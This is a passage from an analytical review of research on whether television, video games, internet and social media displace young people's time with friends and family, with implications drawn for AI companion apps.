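| Clubs and community groups | Notel's residents; Indonesian adults (Olken) | School activities outside lessons in England |
| Time with parents and siblings | American children aged 12 and under, by correlation only (University of Texas at Austin) | |

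### Recording talk at home

A diary can show that a mother and her daughter were in the same room for an hour, but not whether they spoke. Brushe and her colleagues in Australia measured talk with a system called LENA (Language Environment Analysis). A small recorder in the child's vest pocket picks up the sound around her for 16 hours, and software estimates how many words adults spoke nearby, how many sounds the child made, and how many times she and an adult took turns talking.

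Brushe, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk*, followed 220 families and analysed a day's audio from each every six months while the children were 12 to 36 months old. Software flagged electronic noise, and researchers listened to those stretches to separate televisions and tablets from other sources, such as microwaves. Average screen time rose from 88 minutes a day at 12 months to 172 minutes at 36 months.

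At 36 months, each extra minute of screen time was associated with 6.6 fewer adult words, 4.9 fewer sounds from the child and 1.1 fewer conversational turns. There was no reliable association with any of these at 12 months, and none with adult words at 24 months. Brushe and colleagues calculate that a three-year-old with average screen time could be missing 1,139 adult words and 194 conversational turns a day. The three-year-olds heard about 16,300 adult words and took part in 734 turns a day, so the implied loss equals about 7% of the words they heard and 26% of the turns they took part in.

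We can use the word figure to estimate a rough displacement ratio. Over a 16-hour recording, 16,300 words is about 17 a minute, so losing 6.6 words for each minute of screen time is equivalent to losing about 0.4 minutes of ordinary adult talk. This ratio doesn't exactly measure lost interaction, because LENA counts any adult speech within about three metres, including a parent's phone calls.

The figure for conversation is doubtful for the same arithmetical reason. The average is 734 turns, or about 0.8 a minute, so a loss of 1.1 turns for each minute of screen time is more than the average minute contains. The average is higher if we leave out naps, and families may watch at times when they would otherwise be talking a lot. Even so, screen time would have to eliminate nearly all back-and-forth talk to cause a loss that big. It seems more likely that part of the gap reflects differences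 between families.

The statistical adjustments are another reason for caution. Before the researchers took account of family circumstances, screen time at 36 months had no reliable association with conversational turns and was associated with more sounds from the child. The losses at that age appeared only after they adjusted for the child's sex and exact age, the mother's education, the main caregiver's psychological distress, the number of other children at home and how often the family did things like singing together. These adjustments are sensible, but when they change the direction of an estimate, the result depends heavily on whether the list is complete, and nobody can be sure that it is.

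The recordings also miss silent screen use, and LENA agreed with human listeners only 71% of the time about electronic noise, compared with 81% for adult words. Families chose which day to record and avoided days at childcare. The study left out mothers whose education fell between school and university.

An earlier LENA study controlled more directly for differences between families by comparing each child's days of heavy television with the same child's lighter days. Christakis, Gilkerson and colleagues (2009) recorded 329 children aged 2 to 48 months. As Brushe and colleagues report, children made fewer sounds and took part in fewer conversational turns on the heavier days, and each additional hour of audible television was associated with 770 fewer adult words. A family's education and general talkativeness cannot explain why its results differ from one day to another. A bad night's sleep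 could, though, since a tired parent may both leave the television on and talk less.

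## Did video games cost children friends or social skills?

Video games probably had little effect on most children's social skills, and teenagers who played them spent about as much time with friends and family as those who didn't. Both findings come from observing children, not from experiments. In the studies with stronger designs, where chance or a new law affected who could play, researchers mostly measured schoolwork and mood, so those studies provide very little evidence about time with people.

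### Playing alone and playing with friends

Video games, like AI companions, respond to the user. Children can also play them alone or together, which matters a lot for displacement. Suppose a boy plays for 60 minutes after school and would otherwise have spent 20 of those minutes with friends. If he plays alone, he loses 20 minutes of company, so his displacement ratio is 20 ÷ 60, or about 0.33. If a friend plays beside him for 40 of the 60 minutes, he gains a net 20 minutes of company, and the ratio is about −0.33. A researcher who knows only how long he played can't tell whether he gained or lost time with friends.

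*Relation of adolescent video game play to time spent in other activities* (Cummings and Vandewater, 2007) used time-use diaries collected in 2002 and 2003 from 1,491 Americans aged 10 to 19, covering one weekday and one weekend day. Players averaged an hour of gaming on the weekday and an hour and a half on the weekend day. They spent about as much time with family and friends as non-players did. Among players, though, those who spent longer playing without parents or friends spent less time with them in other activities.

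These two results are compatible. If heavy solitary players spent less time with people than the average player, light solitary players must have spent more, and probably at least as much as non-players. As with the television diaries, the link between solitary play and less time with people doesn't show that games displaced that time, because children may play alone when nobody is free. A day also has a fixed length, so more time on one activity tends to go with less time on most others.

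The diaries contain much less evidence about girls. Cummings and Vandewater write in their abstract that 36% of adolescents played, "80% of boys and 20% of girls", but those shares can't average 36% in a sample with similar numbers of boys and girls. More likely, 80% of the players were boys, which would leave only about 107 girls who played.

Players also spent 30% less time reading and 34% less time on homework than non-players. But for every hour a boy played on a school day, he read only two minutes less than a boy who didn't play, according to University of Texas at Austin's *Study on video game playing in N.Y. Times* (2007). Most of that hour must have come from other activities.

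The result for solitary play is more relevant to AI companions. Friends can tease a chatbot together, but a child who confides in one usually does so alone. The finding that players in general saw plenty of their friends therefore offers little reassurance about companions. Positive results about instant messaging offer little reassurance for the same reason.

Online play has since made it harder to record whether children are playing alone or with friends. *The diurnal pattern and social context of screen behaviours in adolescents* uses diaries in which British teenagers noted, for every ten minutes, whether they were alone or with parents, siblings, friends or other adults. A boy playing in his bedroom with a classmate on his headset could reasonably tick either "alone" or "friends".

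### Norwegian children from six to twelve

The most detailed evidence on social skills comes from *Time Spent Gaming and Social Competence in Children* (Hygen, Belsky and colleagues, 2019), which followed 873 children in Trondheim, Norway, at ages 6, 8, 10 and 12. The researchers included extra children with emotional and behavioural problems, then weighted the results to represent the local population. Parents reported the children's gaming time at 6 and 8, and the children reported it themselves at 10 and 12. Boys' average rose from 28 minutes a day to just over two hours, while girls' rose from 14 minutes to 50.

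Teachers rated each child's social competence on a 30-item questionnaire about cooperation, assertion and self-control. Hygen and colleagues did not measure how much time the children spent with other people, so their study only addresses whether children lost social skills. The questionnaire also partly measures classroom behaviour. For example, following a teacher's directions counts towards cooperation, but a child who does that well may still be bad at making up after a quarrel.

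The researchers used a cross-lagged model, which predicts each child's competence and gaming from the same two measures taken two years earlier. In effect, they compared children whose teachers had rated them equally at ten, to see whether those who played more at that age had fallen behind by twelve. They adjusted for sex and the parents' occupational status. They also tried adding body mass index and how often the child played with friends, but left both out of the final model because neither reliably predicted competence or gaming and the main results stayed the same.

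In the table, −0.14 means that a child one standard deviation higher on the earlier measure was on average 0.14 standard deviations lower on the later one:

| Earlier measure | Later measure | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence at 8 | Gaming at 10 | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Competence at 10 | Gaming at 12 | −0.12 | −0.11 (narrowly unreliable) |
| Gaming at 8 | Competence at 10 | no reliable association | no reliable association |
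| Gaming at 10 | Competence at 12 | 0.04 (not reliable) | −0.17 |

Weak social competence predicted more gaming at two ages, but gaming predicted weaker social competence only for girls between ages 10 and 12. Neither gaming nor social competence at age 6 reliably predicted the other at age 8.

All these associations are modest. An eight-year-old girl who scored 13 points (one standard deviation) above average in competence, on a scale that runs to 90, would play about 14 fewer minutes a day at ten. A girl who played about an hour more a day at ten would score about two points lower in competence at twelve, when the average girl scored 68.

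The study found no clear association for boys, and if its model is right, one as strong as the girls' is unlikely. The estimate for boys was 0.04, and we calculate from its reported p-value that the data are compatible with values from roughly −0.08 to 0.16.

### Cause or selection?

Across the whole sample, the raw correlation between gaming at age ten and teachers' ratings at twelve was −0.21, the same as the correlation with their ratings at six. Gaming at ten can't have affected ratings made four years earlier, when these children played for only about 20 minutes a day. Part of both correlations arises because boys play more and get lower ratings, which isn't an effect of gaming. A researcher with data only from ages ten and twelve could easily have read the whole correlation as harm from games.

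The pattern fits compensation. In the Society for Research in Child Development's *Playing Video Games Generally Not Harmful to Boys' Social Development* (2019), a press release about the study, co-author Lars Wichstrøm suggests that children who struggle socially may find games less complicated than dealing with people in person. An earlier study of adolescents that Hygen and colleagues discuss partly supports this. Weaker social competence predicted signs of gaming addiction six months later, but not more time spent gaming, and signs of addiction did not predict weaker competence.

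But weak social skills may not be what makes children play. *Time Spent Gaming and Psychiatric Symptoms in Childhood* (2019), a study of 791 Norwegian children, found that those with more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) at age eight played more at age ten. An impulsive boy may score low on self-control and also struggle to stop playing. In that case, helping him make friends might not change how much he plays.

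The result for girls is harder to explain, and chance alone is not a very good explanation. Hygen and colleagues ran six tests of whether gaming predicted competence, covering three intervals for each sex. The girls' result had a p-value of 0.001, so a result this strong would turn up about once in a thousand tests if there were no true association. The probability of at least one such result in six independent tests is about 0.6%. The difference between girls and boys was also statistically reliable, and the researchers had predicted that any harm would be greater for girls. However, this calculation assumes the model is correct, and a wrong model can produce a tiny p-value even if gaming has no effect.

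Hygen and colleagues suggest that girls tend to have fewer and closer friendships, so a girl who games may lose intimate time that matters more for her social skills. She may also have fewer girls to play with, and others may leave her out. This would explain why the association appeared only after age ten. Between 10 and 12, boys' average playing time rose by almost an hour a day while girls' barely changed, so a girl who played a lot was becoming more unusual. But the explanation implies that gaming is much more sociable for boys. On a five-step scale, ten-year-old boys reported playing with friends only about half a step more often than girls did, and adding this measure to the model made no difference. The measure was a single question about frequency, so it could easily have missed what matters about playing with friends.

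Another possible reason is that the person reporting the gaming changed. The children first reported their own playing time at age ten, so only the interval from 10 to 12 used a child's own report as the predictor. If ten-year-olds knew better than their parents how long they played, the earlier tests could have missed a real association. But girls who were unhappy at school might also have reported their gaming differently.

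Lasting differences between girls could also matter, because the model, unlike a within-person model, doesn't fully separate them from changes in the same girl over time. Hygen and colleagues later used a within-person model with 702 Norwegian children, according to ACAMH's *Does an internet gaming disorder prospectively predict psychiatric symptoms?*, but to study gaming disorder and psychiatric symptoms, not social competence. Until somebody finds the same result in other girls, the finding is only a reasonable hypothesis.

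Other studies give mixed results. *Video Gaming and Its Effects on Children and Adolescents* (King, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 2,442 children aged 7 to 11 in which those who played more had more conflicts with other children and were less inclined to help others. This was clearest among children who played for more than nine hours a week. But the study was correlational, so it can't show whether gaming caused these differences or whether children who already had these traits played more. Hygen and colleagues cite a longitudinal study of the same age group in which competitive play predicted a decline in helpful behaviour among children who played at least 8.5 hours a week, while cooperative play had no effect. Studies that measure only total playing time may therefore miss effects that depend on what children do in the game.

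### Consoles by random assignment and by lottery

Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing at random which children get a game. For *Effects of Video-Game Ownership on Young Boys' Academic and Behavioral Functioning*, Weis and Cerankosky (2010) recruited 64 boys aged six to nine who had no console but whose parents wanted to get them one. They promised each family a PlayStation 2 for joining a study of boys' development, and didn't tell the parents that it was about games. They randomly assigned the boys to get the console either immediately or after four months.

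After four months, the boys with consoles played for 39 minutes a day and the others for 9. They also spent 18 minutes a day on homework, reading and similar activities after school, compared with 32 minutes for the boys who were still waiting. Their reading scores were about two-fifths of a standard deviation lower and their writing scores more than half a standard deviation lower, with no difference in mathematics. This is good evidence that games displaced schoolwork, at least in the first few months. The ratio for schoolwork was:

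(32 − 18) ÷ (39 − 9) ≈ 0.47

So a little under half of the extra playing time came from schoolwork. The other 16 minutes must have come from something else, such as television, toys or playing with a brother. Parents had recorded what their sons did from the end of school until bedtime, but Weis and Cerankosky reported only gaming and academic activities, not time with people. Some of the lost schoolwork time may also have been time with other people, since academic activities included listening to stories, which usually requires someone to read them.

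Ratings by parents and teachers showed no reliable difference in behaviour problems or everyday adaptive skills, though teachers reported more learning problems among boys who received the console. With only 64 boys, the trial could have missed a moderate effect on behaviour, as Weis and Cerankosky acknowledge. It also excluded girls, because the researchers feared they would not play enough for any effect to appear. The trial therefore can't help explain the Norwegian result.

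During the pandemic, shops in Japan sold scarce consoles by lottery, so luck partly determined who could buy one. A larger study by Egami and colleagues, *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020-2022* (2024), used these lotteries and survey data from 97,602 adolescents and adults. It found that owning a console reduced psychological distress and improved life satisfaction by 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations. For adolescents, the benefits were smaller with one type of console and larger with another. The lottery comparisons used far fewer people than the whole survey, with 1,773 in the Nintendo Switch lottery, according to Osaka University's *Video gaming improves mental well-being, landmark study finds* (2024).

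Egami and colleagues estimated effects on mood and satisfaction, not on contact with people. A teenager might have felt better because she could play online with friends she wasn't allowed to visit, or because the game relieved her boredom at home alone. The first would be stimulation, but the second could happen even if she talked to her friends less. We can also learn less from the result about ordinary years, because people were already staying at home during the pandemic and a console had less face-to-face time to displace.

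### China's limits on playing time

China provides a test of the opposite change, because it has restricted minors' access to online games. From October 2019, minors could play for up to 90 minutes a day on weekdays and three hours at weekends and on holidays. Since September 2021, they have been allowed to play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and holidays. If games had been taking time from friends and family, these limits might have returned some of it. The South African study of television suggests this test is imperfect, because children there did not resume lost activities when they watched less.

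It is unclear how far the limits reduced heavy play. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (2023) used playing records from one part of the games industry and found no meaningful fall in heavy play after the 2019 rules. A further analysis found the same for the 2021 rules. But the records covered both children and adults and did not include ages, as Shen reported in the South China Morning Post. If most of the players were adults, even a large fall among children might not have shown in the total. One study cited by King and colleagues found that South Korea's earlier limits on children's play had little effect on the heaviest players.

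In *Restricting Video Games in China*, Wang (2026) used a national survey that distinguished minors from adults to compare how their gaming and internet use changed after the 2021 limit. Minors played less and spent less time online, but he found no clear increase in study time and no short-term improvement in school performance. He found weak evidence that their mental well-being had declined.

In an earlier version of the paper, Wang compared 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds and reported that high-school students' internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day, from an average of 259. He found no reliable increase in study, reading, exercise, sleep, or short-video use, so most of the 56 minutes is unaccounted for. Students may have spent it with friends or family, but he did not examine that. They may also have spent more time watching videos, which the survey did not measure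 because it asked only whether they watched short videos and whether they did so daily.

The limit also affected some young people who were old enough to play freely. In boarding schools, 18-year-olds became less likely to play every day compared with 19-year-olds, although the law applied to neither group. Wang suggests that they were responding to younger schoolmates who could no longer play. This makes 18-year-olds an imperfect comparison group, like the classmates without television in England, and can make the law's effect look too small.

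It also shows how limits on gaming can reduce contact. Wang notes that the most popular games among Chinese minors were team games that required players to coordinate with friends. Stopping a boy from playing on a Tuesday evening could take away an hour with three classmates, even if it gave his parents a chance to talk to him. A study that counted only face-to-face time would include the time with his parents but not the lost hour with his classmates. Banning a companion app would not have this effect, because children use it to talk to an AI rather than to classmates.

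Other data suggest that much of the freed time went to other screens. Wang's separate paper, *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, used estimated iPhone app downloads and revenue and found that gaming apps declined while social media and e-book apps grew. The estimates covered users of all ages and did not measure offline activity. In an industry survey described in The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022), minors ranked social media, texting friends and watching Douyin videos above studying and outdoor events as ways they liked to spend the time saved. Some of that time may therefore have shifted from gaming with friends to texting them.

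Only one of these Chinese studies asked about in-person company. *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 430 heavy players aged 9 to 18 three months after the 2021 limit. All had previously played for at least two hours a day. When they wanted to play but couldn't, 59% watched short videos, 51% watched anime or television series, and 38% went out with family or friends. About 14% got round the limit by using a relative's identity.

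The 38% shows that some heavy players had people to spend time with when they couldn't play. It doesn't show that they spent more time with people than before, because Zhou and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't measure that time. A boy who had always gone out with his cousins on Saturdays could have given the same answer.

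## Did social media replace time spent in person?

Social media probably took little of any one user's time with friends and family, at least among the adults whom researchers have studied most closely. But American teenagers as a group see their friends in person much less than earlier generations did, and social media may be part of the reason. Both can be true, because a teenager who quits social media while their friends stay on it still has friends who are at home using it.

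### Pittsburgh families go online

In 1995 and 1996 Robert Kraut and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection, and software recorded how much each person used the internet. *Internet paradox* (1998) covers 169 people in 73 households during their first year or two online. They used the internet mainly to communicate, yet those who used it more came to talk less with their families at home. Their social circles also shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed.

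Teenagers seemed to suffer most from using the internet. Gross, Juvonen and Gable (2002) report that Kraut's team suspected teenagers were neglecting local friends and family for weak relationships with strangers online. But every family in the team's study had internet access, so the team could only compare heavier users with lighter ones.

*Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) reports a follow-up survey of the families in 1998. Over two to three years, heavier internet use no longer predicted less talk at home or a smaller social circle. Of the original harms, only higher stress remained. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) is a book chapter adapted from the article.

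Kiesler and colleagues favor the explanation that many more people had come online. When the study began, few of the participants' friends and relatives had internet access, so participants who spent an evening online usually spent it without them. By 1998, more than four times as many Americans had access at home. But the participants had also become more experienced at using the internet, and the study can't separate the two explanations. If the first is right, AI companions are more like the internet in 1995 than in 1998, because a child talking to a companion isn't talking to friends, even if those friends have companions too.

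The team then tried to run a proper experiment with people who had just bought a computer. They offered half of the households free internet service and gave the other half $225 instead. Within six months, 94% of the first group had internet access, but so did 84% of the second. If access had reduced each person's time with friends by 20 minutes a day, the two groups would have differed by only a tenth of that, or two minutes, which is too little for a study of this size to detect. The researchers gave up on the experiment and compared people by how much they used the internet.

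This second study also included recent television buyers, and followed 446 people for a year. Heavier internet users increased their face-to-face contact with family and friends slightly more than lighter users did. The increase was greater among adults than teenagers, though teenagers who used the internet more seemed to gain in support and family communication. As households went online, watching television was the only home activity that declined overall, and almost all of that decline was among adults.

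Extraverts gained more from using the internet than introverts, who became lonelier the more they used it. The average didn't show this harm to the people most vulnerable to it. This is a reason to look separately at children with few friends, even when a study finds no harm overall.

### Dutch teenagers who messaged their friends

In a 2005 survey of Dutch 10- to 17-year-olds, Valkenburg and Peter tested whether online communication displaces time with friends or stimulates it. Respondents spent an average of 2 hours 11 minutes a day on instant messaging and 12 minutes in public chatrooms. They rated how often they met their friends and went out with them on a scale from 1 (never) to 9 (several times a day).

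Teenagers who messaged more saw their friends slightly more often, which fits the stimulation hypothesis. The association was 0.15 standard deviations. We calculate that a teenager who messaged three hours a day more than another would score about a quarter of a point higher on the nine-point scale. Valkenburg and Peter acknowledge that causation could run the other way, since sociable teenagers have more people to message.

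The result for public chatrooms is more relevant to AI companions, because teenagers often used chatrooms to talk to strangers. Only 37% often or always used them to talk with existing friends, far fewer than for instant messaging. Chatroom use had no reliable association with seeing friends, and the estimate was quite precise. We calculate from its margin of error that an hour a day in chatrooms was associated with a score for seeing friends between 0.06 points lower and 0.12 points higher.

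That is reassuring about how often these teenagers met their friends, but the scale didn't measure how long they spent together. A boy who used to stay at a friend's house until supper but now goes home after half an hour to chat online would still tick the same box.

By the end of the decade, the Dutch result was typical. *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2009) found that several studies from the 1990s had suggested harm, while more recent ones tended to report the opposite.

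### Two tests and a trial with adults

Social media differs from instant messaging in that people can spend hours looking at it without talking to anyone. In *Two Tests of Social Displacement Through Social Media Use* (2018), Hall, Kearney and Xing tested whether people who used social media lost contact with others, first over years and then over hours.

The first test used a national sample of 2,774 American adults from Generation X between 2009 and 2011, when many of them were joining Facebook. It measured direct contact by how often they left the house, visited friends, talked on the phone and went to meetings, according to University of Kansas' *Study dispels notion that social media displaces human contact* (2018). Those who had adopted social media in 2009 had less contact in 2011, as displacement would predict, but the researchers concluded that the test didn't support displacement.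 In a later paper, Hall explained that adoption was unrelated to contact in 2009 and 2010, and that a sample this large can by chance produce an association that looks reliable. He may be right, but the drop could also have appeared late because friendships can take a couple of years to fade.

For the second test, the researchers texted 116 people, half of them students, five times a day for five days. Each text asked about social media use and direct contact in the previous ten minutes. People who had used social media earlier in the day were no less likely to be talking to somebody face to face later. This is good evidence against a quick effect, in which an hour on Facebook at lunchtime puts someone off company in the evening. A five-day study can't detect a slow effect, and Hall and his co-authors say the right timescale for studying displacement is still unclear.

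Hall, Johnson and Ross, in *Where Does the Time Go?*, ran a trial to see how people would spend the time if they gave up social media. They randomly assigned daily users to carry on as usual or to abstain for one, two, three or four weeks. For 28 days, participants reported how they divided 16 hours of each day among 19 activities, and the researchers set up accounts that followed them online to check that they had stopped. The final sample was 135 adults with a median age of 20, most of them women.

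On days when they were free to use social media, participants spent 72 minutes on it. Their diaries show where the time seemed to go when they abstained:

| Activity | Using social media, minutes a day | Abstaining, minutes a day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 99 | 133 | +34 |
| Childcare | 33 | 52 | +19 |
| Cooking and cleaning | 36 | 47 | +11 |
| Browsing the internet | 24 | 33 | +9 |
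| Sleep within the 16 hours | 38 | 47 | +9 |
| Driving | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Socialising at work or school | 29 | 22 | −7 |
| Socialising with close friends and family | 113 | 108 | −5 (not reliable) |

People who gave up social media did more work and housework but did not spend more time with their friends. The displacement ratio for close friends and family was −5 ÷ 72, or about −0.07, which is too close to zero to count as stimulation.

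Some of the other differences may not be effects of abstaining. Only 31% of participants had children, so if parents filled in the same share of diaries in both conditions, the extra 19 minutes of childcare would mean an extra hour a day for each parent. It seems more likely that parents filled in more of the abstaining diaries. In a comparison of the same 69 people on and off social media, only work and browsing increased reliably when they abstained. This matters for displacement because childcare counts as time with family, although it is parents' time with their children, not children's time with friends.

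The trial also couldn't rule out a modest reduction in time spent with other people. The same people filled in many diaries, so 3,026 days of data provide much less information than data from 3,026 separate people would. We estimate that the result for friends and family could easily be off by 15 minutes a day in either direction. That margin is consistent with a displacement ratio of 0.1, about as large as our estimate for village meetings in Indonesia.

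Another problem is that 97 of the 232 people who enrolled in the trial were missing from the final sample. The researchers removed 31 of them because they hadn't stayed off social media for more than four days. These may have been the people with the strongest habits, who had the most time to get back.

Participants' impressions supported the displacement idea more than their diaries did. Among those who commented on feeling connected, about two-thirds said they had communicated more while off social media. One wrote that they had to "go out and interact with people or call them up". The others who commented felt less in touch because they could no longer see what their friends were doing. The diary categories wouldn't have captured an increase in texting, so both groups may have been right.

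Hall and colleagues add that people who quit social media probably don't spend the time on the same activities they gave up when they started using it. The South African study found this pattern with television.

### Each generation goes out less

The best evidence that social media displaced time with friends comes from comparing teenagers of the same age in different years. In *Less in-person social interaction with peers among U.S. adolescents* (2019), the psychologist Jean Twenge and her colleagues did this using surveys of 8.2 million American adolescents and new college students from 1976 to 2017. College-bound high-school seniors in 2016 spent an hour less per day with their peers in person than those in the late 1980s.

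Twenge reports in The Conversation's *Teens have less face time with their friends* that 52% of 17- and 18-year-olds in their last year of school got together with friends almost every day in the late 1970s, but by 2017 only 28% did. Fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds went to about 17 fewer parties a year than in the 1980s. The decline began long before social media but sped up after 2010, as smartphones spread.

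The timing is suggestive, but many other things changed too. If social media caused the whole hour's loss, and teenagers spent as much time on it then as the recent average of 2.8 hours a day, the displacement ratio would be:

60 ÷ 168 ≈ 0.36

This is probably too high, since some of the decline happened before social media existed.

Hall and Liu reply that there is very little direct or causal evidence that social media takes time from face-to-face contact, and that social media more likely displaces other media. Hall plotted official time-use data from the United States, Britain and Australia between 1995 and 2021. Face-to-face time fell steadily and at a similar rate in all three countries, starting well before social media (University of Kansas, *In-person socialization down, but social media isn’t to blame, researcher says*, 2022). Hall thinks longer hours of work and commuting better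 explain the decline.

That explanation works better for adults than for teenagers. Twenge and her colleagues found that teenagers did less paid work than before, while their homework and extracurricular time hardly changed. The timing differs too. Big Think reports that American 15- and 16-year-olds went out with friends 2.5 times a week in 1996, 2.3 times in 2006 and 1.5 times in 2020, just before the pandemic, so 80% of the fall came after 2006. Hall's line might have been less steady if he had plotted teenagers separately.

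Young people also seem to have lost more time in person than the population as a whole. *Declines in non‐digital social interaction among Americans, 2003–2017* (Twenge and Spitzberg, 2020) found a fall of 10 to 11 minutes a day among Americans aged 15 and over. Big Think quotes Twenge as saying that adolescents and young adults lost 25 minutes a day between 2012 and 2019 alone.

Yet in Twenge's own data, teenagers who used social media more than others of their generation also saw their friends in person more, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that social media displaced that time.

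Keith Hampton's research group at Michigan State University similarly found that teenagers' time online and time with people tended to complement each other. The finding comes from a dissertation, summarised by the university's Quello Center, that followed 653 students from 18 mostly rural Michigan schools using surveys in 2019 and 2022. Gaming and browsing predicted better internet skills, which in turn predicted more social interaction and extracurricular activities.

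These results are more relevant than Hall's trials because they come from teenagers. But the two surveys were three years apart with a pandemic in between, so students' friendships could have changed for many reasons unrelated to screens. The measure of online time also combined social media with games, videos and browsing. And because all these students had classmates who were online, comparing them can't show how much time they would have spent together if nobody had been online.

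### Why a lone abstainer may gain nothing

Twenge explains the contradiction by distinguishing the group from the individual. An invented group of ten friends shows how this works. Five are outgoing and five are quieter, and then all ten join Instagram:

| | Outgoing friends | Quieter friends |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week together before Instagram | 10 | 6 |
| Hours a week on Instagram | 12 | 8 |
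| Hours a week together afterwards | 8 | 4 |

Suppose Instagram has cut everyone's time with friends by two hours a week. A researcher who collects data only afterwards finds that the heaviest users see their friends twice as much as the lightest users do. She could easily conclude that Instagram increases time with friends, because she has no record of how much time each group spent with friends before.

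Suppose one of the outgoing girls deletes her account. She has 12 hours free, but her friends are still at home scrolling, so she still sees them for 8 hours a week. Researchers who had randomly assigned her to quit would correctly conclude that quitting gave her no more time with friends. But if all ten quit together, they might go back to meeting as much as before.

We can write this as a simple equation for each person's time with friends:

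time together = what it would be without Instagram − *b* × own use − *c* × friends' average use

Here *b* is the effect of a person's own use and *c* is the effect of her friends' use. In the invented group, *b* is 0 and *c* is 0.2, because everyone loses 2 hours together when average use is 10 hours. A trial like Hall's, in which people abstain one at a time, estimates only *b*. When a whole generation takes up social media, both kinds of use change at once, so the effect is *b* + *c*. So Hall could be right that *b* is close to zero, and Twenge could also be right that social media has reduced the time teenagers spend together.

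This shows that the findings are compatible, not that *c* is large. Twenge's evidence for *c* is a trend, and anything else that kept teenagers at home in the same years, such as more anxious parents, would produce the same trend. Television provides somewhat better evidence. In the Australian towns that Murray and Kippax studied, children with access to television spent less time outside, even though heavier viewers played more. In Indonesia, Olken found that informal visits fell most among households without a television.

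Some evidence also suggests that people use social media because their friends do. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, describes research in which people would pay far less to use these platforms than they would demand to give them up. He argues that many people know they would be better off if everyone used the platforms less. A girl might prefer that her whole class met in the park, but still keep her account because her classmates are on social media now.

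AI companions should have a smaller group effect than social media, at least for now. Friends don't need to join the same companion app to talk to one another, so nobody has to get one to avoid being left out. Only 13% of American teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey used a companion daily, so a girl who gave hers up would still have plenty of friends who weren't spending the evening with one. Trials with individual teenagers should therefore miss less of the displacement from companions than from social media. That would change if most of her friends became heavy users, because she would then have fewer people to spend time with even if she never used one herself.

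### Sociable people in Europe

*Internet use, social media, and wellbeing* (Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy, 2026), in the *World Happiness Report 2026*, tested whether other people's use matters, though it measured well-being and not time together. It used surveys from 30 European countries between 2016 and 2024. Respondents ranged from Generation Z to baby boomers, so most were adults.

People choose how much to use the internet, and unhappy people may use it more. The researchers tried to address this by using local internet speeds. Faster connections encourage people to spend more time online, but individuals don't choose their local network's speed. If speed affects well-being only by changing internet use, comparing faster and slower areas shows the effect of use. Ordinary comparisons showed no negative effect on well-being, but this method did, and the effect was strongest for Generation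 Z.

Internet use did more harm to people who said they were highly socially active, which Ozkok and colleagues see as consistent with displacement. Compensation can't easily explain this result, since these people already had company. Internet use was also beneficial when few people in someone's demographic group used social media, and increasingly harmful as more of them did.

Both results fit the idea of a group effect, but they could have other causes. Fast internet is more common in prosperous cities, where life differs in many other ways. Sociable people could also feel worse because social media makes them compare themselves with more people, even if they see their friends as much as before. Researchers also dispute how much screen time affects well-being. In Pittsburgh in 1998 and 1999, by contrast, extraverts benefited most. Perhaps that changed because many more people are online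 now, but the two studies measured different things, so comparing them can't settle the question.

### Australia's age limit

A law could provide a much better test of the group effect, because it can take a whole class off social media at once. In December 2025 Australia began requiring major platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. If social media had been keeping these children apart, they should have started to meet more in person.

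Australia's social media ban for under-16s has so far changed too little to show whether social media replaced time spent in person. University of Newcastle researchers surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and three months after, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, some with fake or borrowed accounts. Daily use stayed about the same among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

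Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, found much the same. Account ownership fell from 52% to 42%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). But Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often in March 2026 as before the law.

Both evaluations have reported results on accounts and use, but not on time with friends. Even a good measure of that time would probably not have detected a change yet. If the 10% of children who lost their accounts had each gained half an hour a day with friends, the average for all children would have risen by only three minutes a day. They probably gained less, since most of their friends were still online. A child who obeyed the law in its first months was therefore in much the same position as the girl who deleted Instagram on her own.

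*Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that the regulator also found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. But most children were still on social media, so few had extra time to spend on chatbots.

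## Why do studies of displacement disagree?

Researchers can get opposite answers about displacement from the same people, depending on how they measure time, whom they compare and what they adjust for. Many studies that report no effect are too imprecise to rule one out, so some of them don't conflict with the studies that find displacement.

### How well people report their own use

Most displacement research relies on people's own estimates of how long they use a medium. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined studies that compared such estimates with logs, the automatic records from a phone, computer or network. Across 66 comparisons, estimates and logs correlated at only 0.38. The average estimate was within 5% of the average log in just 3 of 49 comparisons, and the rest split evenly between overestimates and underestimates.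 Only two of the correlations came from adolescents, so we know less about how accurately adolescents estimate their use.

If the errors are random, they make any association look weaker. Suppose the true correlation between time with a companion and time with friends is −0.30, and a survey's estimates of companion use correlate at 0.38 with actual use. Even with a perfect measure of time with friends, the survey would on average find a correlation of only about −0.11 (−0.30 × 0.38).

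But the errors may not be random. According to *Real-world adolescent smartphone use is associated with improvements in mood*, people with lower well-being tend to overestimate their phone and social media use. Two girls might each use a companion for 30 minutes a day. If one is lonely and worries that she is always on it, she might report 60 minutes, while the other correctly reports 30. In a survey, the lonelier girl would look like the heavier user.

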